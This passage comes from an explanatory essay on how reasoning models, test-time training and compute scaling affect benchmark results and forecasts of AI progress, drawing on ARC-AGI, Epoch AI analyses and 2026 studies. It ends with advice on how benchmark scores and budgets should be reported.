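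The costs are only roughly comparable, since a commercial price includes the provider's profit while the contest figure covers rented hardware. The general models may also have won partly through specialised training on ARC. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. They conclude that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. Such training would make the general models' success weaker support for the bitter lesson.

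The built-in knowledge also may not have held the small systems back. The rotations are close to exact symmetries, which need not become a hindrance as compute grows. The limit may instead be how little else these networks have learned. VARC gained under 5 points per tenfold increase in test-time training. At that rate, it would need more than seven further tenfold increases to go from 40% to the o3 preview's 75.7%. Applying the same procedure to a frontier model would show whether the transformations still help a model that has learned much more.

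### Training on one open problem

One version of test-time training uses reinforcement learning and relies much less on knowledge of one kind of problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one unsolved problem at a time. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted a small set of added weights. A run cost about $500.

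The goal is a single excellent solution, so average quality doesn't matter. Training therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's score and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. When β is 10, an attempt that scores 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6. The system also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, which it chooses with a rule similar to that of Monte Carlo tree search.

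The results were good but uneven:

- In a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, the task is to lower an upper bound. The best human result was 0.380927, and Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches with fixed models, had reached 0.380924. Test-time training reached 0.380876.
- For a common operation in protein-structure prediction, the model wrote a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry in a past contest. In another contest, it did not beat the best human entry.
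- In two past programming contests, its solutions would have placed first, though in one it started from another AI system's solution that would have placed fifth.
- On a second mathematical inequality, it fell short of AlphaEvolve's result.

Plain sampling explains part of the success in mathematics. The best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model gave 0.380906 on the Erdős problem, which already beat AlphaEvolve. But sampling did much worse on the H100 program. The researchers tested the two parts of their method separately on that task, using the same number of attempts each time.

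| Weight updates | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes, with the standard objective | No | 5,329 |
| Yes, with the new objective | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes, with the standard objective | Yes | 1,986 |
| Yes, with the new objective | Yes | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing. Once the system reused earlier solutions, training with the new objective cut the time by a further 42%, compared with only 4% for the standard objective. The share of the improvement credited to training therefore depends on whether training is added before or after reuse, as with reasoning training and longer answers. The difference between the two objectives is good evidence that method matters, because the number of attempts stayed the same.

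Researchers have since tried to reduce the compute that test-time training needs or to prepare the model better. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests ideas, while a stronger model with fixed weights carries them out. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model beforehand on 371 optimisation tasks. This improved its results on 22 new tasks and also helped when the model was then trained with test-time reinforcement learning on mathematical tasks.

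Written notes may be able to replace the weight updates. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and had the model record practical lessons and successful ideas to use in later attempts. On five mathematical tasks, the notes gave better results than test-time training with about 83% to 85% less computation. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862.

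The margins are very small, and Liu and colleagues took the test-time training results from the original papers instead of repeating those runs. Their run with neither notes nor training reached 0.380945, worse than the 0.380906 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues got from plain sampling with the same model. Differences of this size may come partly from luck. The large reduction in computation is more convincing, and suggests that a system can learn from its attempts on one problem without changing the model.

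## How does the answer change the claim that benchmarks fall to scaling?

People who expect rapid AI progress often say that benchmarks fall to scaling, meaning that models will do well on any test once developers use enough computation. This slogan covers at least three claims. Reasoning models seem to support it, because they use more computation and score higher, but they are evidence against one of the three.

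### Three claims behind one slogan

The pre-training claim is that larger pre-training runs are enough to beat benchmarks. The known-methods claim is that more compute is enough if developers can use it for any method they already know, such as reinforcement learning or test-time search, without changing those methods. The open-ended claim is that compute is enough when combined with whatever new ways of using it researchers discover.

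These claims can be far apart. Suppose that on a benchmark of hard scheduling problems, the largest conventional model scores 5% and a model with a tenth of its pre-training compute scores 3%. A reasoning model already on sale scores 60% when it writes 100,000 tokens per problem and 50% when it writes 10,000.

| Claim | What would count against it | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
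| Pre-training | Scores stay low over a wide range of pre-training budgets | 5% |
| Known methods | Scores level off on every known axis, alone and in combination | 60% |
| Open-ended | Very little, unless its supporters name methods, a budget and a date | Unknown |

If each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 2 points, a hundred times more compute would raise the score from 5% to 9%, and reaching 60% would take more than 27 tenfold increases. The claim that this benchmark resists scaling is therefore true for pre-training but not for reasoning.

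The pre-training version of the claim is the easiest to test. ARC-AGI-1 results are evidence against it, because scores barely rose while developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold.

The known-methods claim is harder to refute because the axes interact. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a reinforcement learning run could level off on one model, but the same recipe reached a higher ceiling on a larger one, so a single flat curve isn't enough to refute the claim.

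The claim also depends on what "known" means and as of what date. *STaR* trained a model on its own successful reasoning in 2022, but nobody published a curve showing large, regular gains from this method until September 2024. If any published idea counts as known, the method was known well before o1, but the claim then covers almost everything that developers later do. Reasoning training was a new axis when o1 appeared if an axis needs a measured curve to count as known.

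The open-ended claim is hard to refute because any success supports it, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right technique yet. Its supporters could make it testable by predicting, for example, that reasoning models trained with methods published by October 2026 will score 90% on the scheduling benchmark by the end of 2028, for at most $100 a problem. But that would make it a known-methods claim. Predicting a 90% score by any method would also be testable, but a hand-written scheduling program would make that prediction true, so we would learn little about scaling from its success.

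### Which benchmarks gain from reasoning?

If compute on known axes were enough everywhere, reasoning should help on most kinds of tests. It helped on about 90% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison with conventional models. The exceptions included GeoBench, which tests locating photographs, and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which tests creative fiction. The gains were largest in mathematics. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain on a mock AIME four times its gain on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

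Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, and that AI companies have worked especially hard on mathematics. Fiction is harder to grade, so it is harder to train on. Guessing a photograph's location may depend more on how well a model understands images, and developers have probably trained less for it.

Two of the benchmarks fit this explanation poorly. VPCT also requires models to interpret images, yet reasoning models did notably better on it. AidanBench asks for creative, open-ended answers, and several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which was known for its writing and probably had more training compute. Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

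Studies from 2026 still find large differences between tasks:

- *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and conventional models from the same families on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark and worse in every pairing on another. On a third, the conventional models won most of the comparisons.
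- *R2-Write* (2026) found only modest gains on open-ended writing. Checking and backtracking helped the models in mathematics, but they rarely did either when they reasoned about a piece of writing.
- *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one example. Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks where it was already close to the maximum score.
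- *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open models. Thinking added almost 14 points on each of two tasks but cost 8.9 points on estimating volumes and 7.4 on counting visible floors. The average gain over all tasks was 0.9 points.

A program can check answers about volumes, floor counts and palindromes, which makes reasoning training possible on these tasks but doesn't guarantee that thinking will help. Developers also have to train on similar problems, and the task has to benefit from being worked out in steps. Writing down intermediate results helps someone add a long list of numbers, but it won't help them recognise a street they have never seen.

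*Post-Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar account of OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark for comparing long and short thinking. Extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It does little for simple factual questions and can make the answers worse. The benchmark includes 72 domains where thinking helps little or not at all, but its designers selected them for that reason, so the number doesn't measure how common such domains are.

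These results are weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026. Most come from smaller open models, and the 3D study limited its main comparison to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short. Switching thinking off doesn't undo reasoning training, so if a model scores the same in both modes, the training may have improved both. Epoch AI's comparison of separate models better measures the whole effect, but it is hard to repeat when nearly all leading models are reasoning models.

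### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although those slopes imply 85%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3x to 3.1x.

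Supporters of the known-methods claim can attribute this to a new compute axis. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took this view in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that companies were at a "crossover point" because spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains. People who give more credit to new methods can reply that developers had been adding compute all along, and progress sped up only when they found a better use for it.

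The timing doesn't prove either account. The estimated date of the change is 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September, after the interval ends. Taken literally, the estimate implies that progress sped up before any reasoning models were on the market.

But the fitting method may have made the date too early. Because the two lines had to meet, the fit could not represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the two kinds of models and found that the best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for conventional ones. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. If extended backwards, it would cross the conventional line around February 2024. A jump in September could therefore look like a gradual acceleration that began months earlier.

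Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, and separate lines also fit best there. Progress accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, and a smooth acceleration needs no single event to explain it.

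The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2, is another case where answers are easy to check but reasoning models brought no visible acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, but there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

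Even if the change happened in September 2024, its cause would be uncertain. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more test-time compute, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

### What does GPT-5's smaller training run show?

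GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher on the index than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. GPT-5 probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each new generation of GPT.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would amount to about 56-fold over that period, but the largest models were not always the best.

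Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures. A developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning techniques, it could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and training data, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

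GPT-5 seemed to confirm the view that scaling was over. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, presents this view but gives more support to the alternative that pre-training had only paused. Josh You of Epoch AI, who did not expect a pre-training run 100 times larger than GPT-4's until 2027, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Such a run would have occupied roughly half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

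Some evidence also suggests that pre-training was still working as expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted. Its poor reputation may therefore have come from being compared with reasoning models that were improving faster.

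GPT-5 is strong evidence that progress in 2025 did not require larger pre-training runs, though it does not show that a larger run would have failed. The pre-training claim could still be true of some benchmarks, but developers had found a much cheaper way to improve on many of them.

The estimate also counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of its projections. So total compute may have grown even though the final run shrank. Someone who credits compute for the progress could argue that OpenAI found the better method through the extra experiments.

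Synthetic data complicates the accounting further. If a large model writes training examples for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but before the reinforcement learning it had learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

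Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because labs could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning cheaply for much more than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This account fits the prediction but can't confirm it, because it doesn't give the amount of compute.

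### Forecasting along a known axis

Once an axis is established, simple extrapolation can work well. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, based on releases up to June 2026, gives a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

Extrapolating the conventional line to June 2026 would have badly underestimated the best model's score. The line reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The difference is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

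A wide interval would not have given much early warning either. The 90% interval around the conventional line reaches about 137.7 in September 2024, so it includes the 136.6 scored by OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released with o1-preview. The first score clearly outside the interval was o1's 142.7 in December. Forecasters at the time would have had even less data, because Epoch AI drew the line using models released as late as February 2025.

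Forecasters can sometimes foresee that growth along a known scaling axis will slow, as Epoch AI did for reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable hard problems. But neither warning helps predict when somebody will find a new axis.

Forecasters can allow for this by forecasting the two cases separately. Suppose a forecaster knows only about pre-training and expects the scheduling benchmark to reach 9% in three years, but sees a 20% chance each year that researchers will find a new axis, which would raise the score to 60%. The chance that they find one within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The average forecast is then 34%, a score that neither case would produce. It is much more informative to report a 51% chance of about 9% and a 49% chance of about 60%.

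Estimating the 20% is the hard part. Long reasoning and test-time training both became important on ARC-AGI within about a year, but two examples are too few to calculate a reliable rate. Forecasters would also have to decide how different a technique must be to count as a new axis.

### What should a benchmark score include?

The scheduling benchmark scores of 5% and 60% are both correct, but neither means much without the conditions that produced it. Hariri and colleagues argue that a score describes the whole system that produced it, including the model, the prompt, the method of choosing among answers, any verifier, the budget and the stopping rule. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

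Reporting the budget as a single figure can hide important differences. One system might write a chain of 100,000 tokens, while another writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and takes a vote. Both generate 100,000 tokens, but they need different amounts of sequential work and fail for different reasons.

The token count can also leave out the compute used to choose an answer. Some methods compare every answer with every other, which takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 answers and 12,720 for 160. Doubling the number of answers therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

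Hariri and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the accuracy of the submitted answer separately from how often at least one of the system's attempts was correct, along with the cost and the statistical uncertainty. For the scheduling benchmark, a useful report would include scores at several token budgets, whether the model could run code, and the 5% score without reasoning.

### How long will a benchmark last?

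Tests on larger models can mislead designers about whether a new benchmark will remain difficult, as the addition task used by Laber and colleagues illustrates. At the rate their larger models improved, a model needs about 28 times as many weights to handle lists ten times as long. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so a model that handles lists ten times as long as that one can would need about 2 trillion.

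A benchmark of very long sums could therefore look durable if models only got larger, even after a huge increase in that one kind of compute. But a model that can run code could solve it, however long the lists are, with a one-line program that uses almost no compute.

Designers who claim that a benchmark is durable should therefore specify the methods and budgets they tried. For the scheduling problems, they could say that no conventional model scored above 5% when answering directly, and that the best reasoning model scored 60% with 100,000 tokens and no tools. They could also test repeated sampling with a realistic verifier and, separately, a conventional scheduling program. If the program scores 95%, the benchmark may still measure how well language models reason unaided, but it should not be described as difficult for computers.

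Designers can also fix the budget, as WeirdML does by allowing five attempts. This makes it easier to compare models released years apart, because later systems can't raise their scores just by making more attempts. But a fixed budget may understate what users could achieve by paying for more computation. Reporting scores under both a fixed and an open budget would let readers see how much the models have improved and what people can get from them.
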